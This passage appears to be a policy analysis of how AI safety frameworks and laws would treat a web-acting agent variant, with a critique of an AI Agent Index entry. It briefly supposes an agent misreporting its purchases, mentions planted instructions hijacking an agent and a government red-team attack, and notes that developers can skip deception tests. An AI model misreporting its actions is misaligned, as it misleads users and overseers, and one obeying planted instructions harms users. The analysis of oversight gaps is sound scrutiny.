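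Suppose OpenAI or Google releases a variant like the o3-based Operator in December 2026. The parent model is below every dangerous-capability threshold, and the extra training is light. The variant has no terminal, but it can now act on websites where the user is logged in. Where OpenAI has described its duties under the two laws, the table follows that description.

| Rule | Likely result | What is unclear |
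|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | The variant inherits its parent's rating | Whether acting on websites makes the parent's reports inapplicable |
| Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | A comparison with the parent, but probably no full assessment | Whether using a mouse and keyboard is a new capability or just a new tool |
| EU code | An updated report if the new use materially increases a systemic risk | How large the increase must be, and whether the variant needs its own report |
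| SB 53 | A report if the change is substantial | What makes a change substantial |
| RAISE Act | Nothing before 1 January 2027 | How it will apply to variants released after that |

Only the first row applied to the real launch in May 2025. OpenAI was probably entitled to apply o3's rating to the variant, because its argument in the addendum closely matches the footnote.

The best counterargument is that OpenAI had adapted two evaluations for the first Operator. If adding visual browsing to GPT-4o warranted testing, so did adding it to the more capable o3. OpenAI could reply that the framework had since changed and that January's results were low, though this was partly because Operator misread screens.

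The EU code is the most likely to give a different answer, because one can argue that access to a user's accounts increases risk even if the model hasn't changed. But the harm would have to be very large, and one wrong purchase is trivial by this standard. A single planted instruction would have to cost 100,000 users $10,000 each to cause $1 billion in losses. That was hardly plausible for a research preview limited to Pro subscribers, but it is less far-fetched for an agent with many millions of users and access to their bank accounts.

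It is unclear whether the variant counts as substantially modified under California law, because it is described as having had "minimal additional training" but can now spend money. Even if the law required a report, a five-page addendum that mostly refers to the parent model's results might be enough.

If OpenAI learned that the variant misreported its purchases twice as often as its parent, the Preparedness Framework would not require it to act, because the parent is below High. Google's framework would require action only if the model had also reached the stealth level. On OpenAI's reading of the EU code, the finding would matter only if it undermined the case for accepting a risk of disaster. If that reading is right, a developer can skip the test that would reveal the problem without breaking any of these rules.

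### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index, a public survey, collects published information about deployed agents, including their safety documents. Its entry for ChatGPT agent gives the Preparedness Framework as the safety policy and links to the July 2025 system card. The entry lists evaluations for jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias, dangerous capabilities and autonomy, among others, but none for deception or other misalignment.

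The entry also notes that the agent can sometimes continue when a user doesn't respond to its request for feedback, but that certain actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, require the user's input. The Index lists compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT".

Some of the entry is incomplete or out of date. It names only SecureBio as an outside tester, although the UK's AISI and FAR.AI also tested the agent. It describes the agent in one place as able to use stored memories, but notes in another that OpenAI had disabled memory at launch. It also links to the July 2025 card without warning that the card may not describe the later models the entry lists.

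The entry lists "None found" under known incidents. That may be correct, since CAISI's successful attack on the agent was a test, but a customer who read only that line would not learn about the attack.

A survey of public documents can't detect tests that a developer kept private. OpenAI may well have tested ChatGPT agent for deception without publishing the results. The existence of a document also doesn't show how much testing went into it. This is a particular problem with addenda, which OpenAI still publishes. In October 2026, for example, it published an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra.
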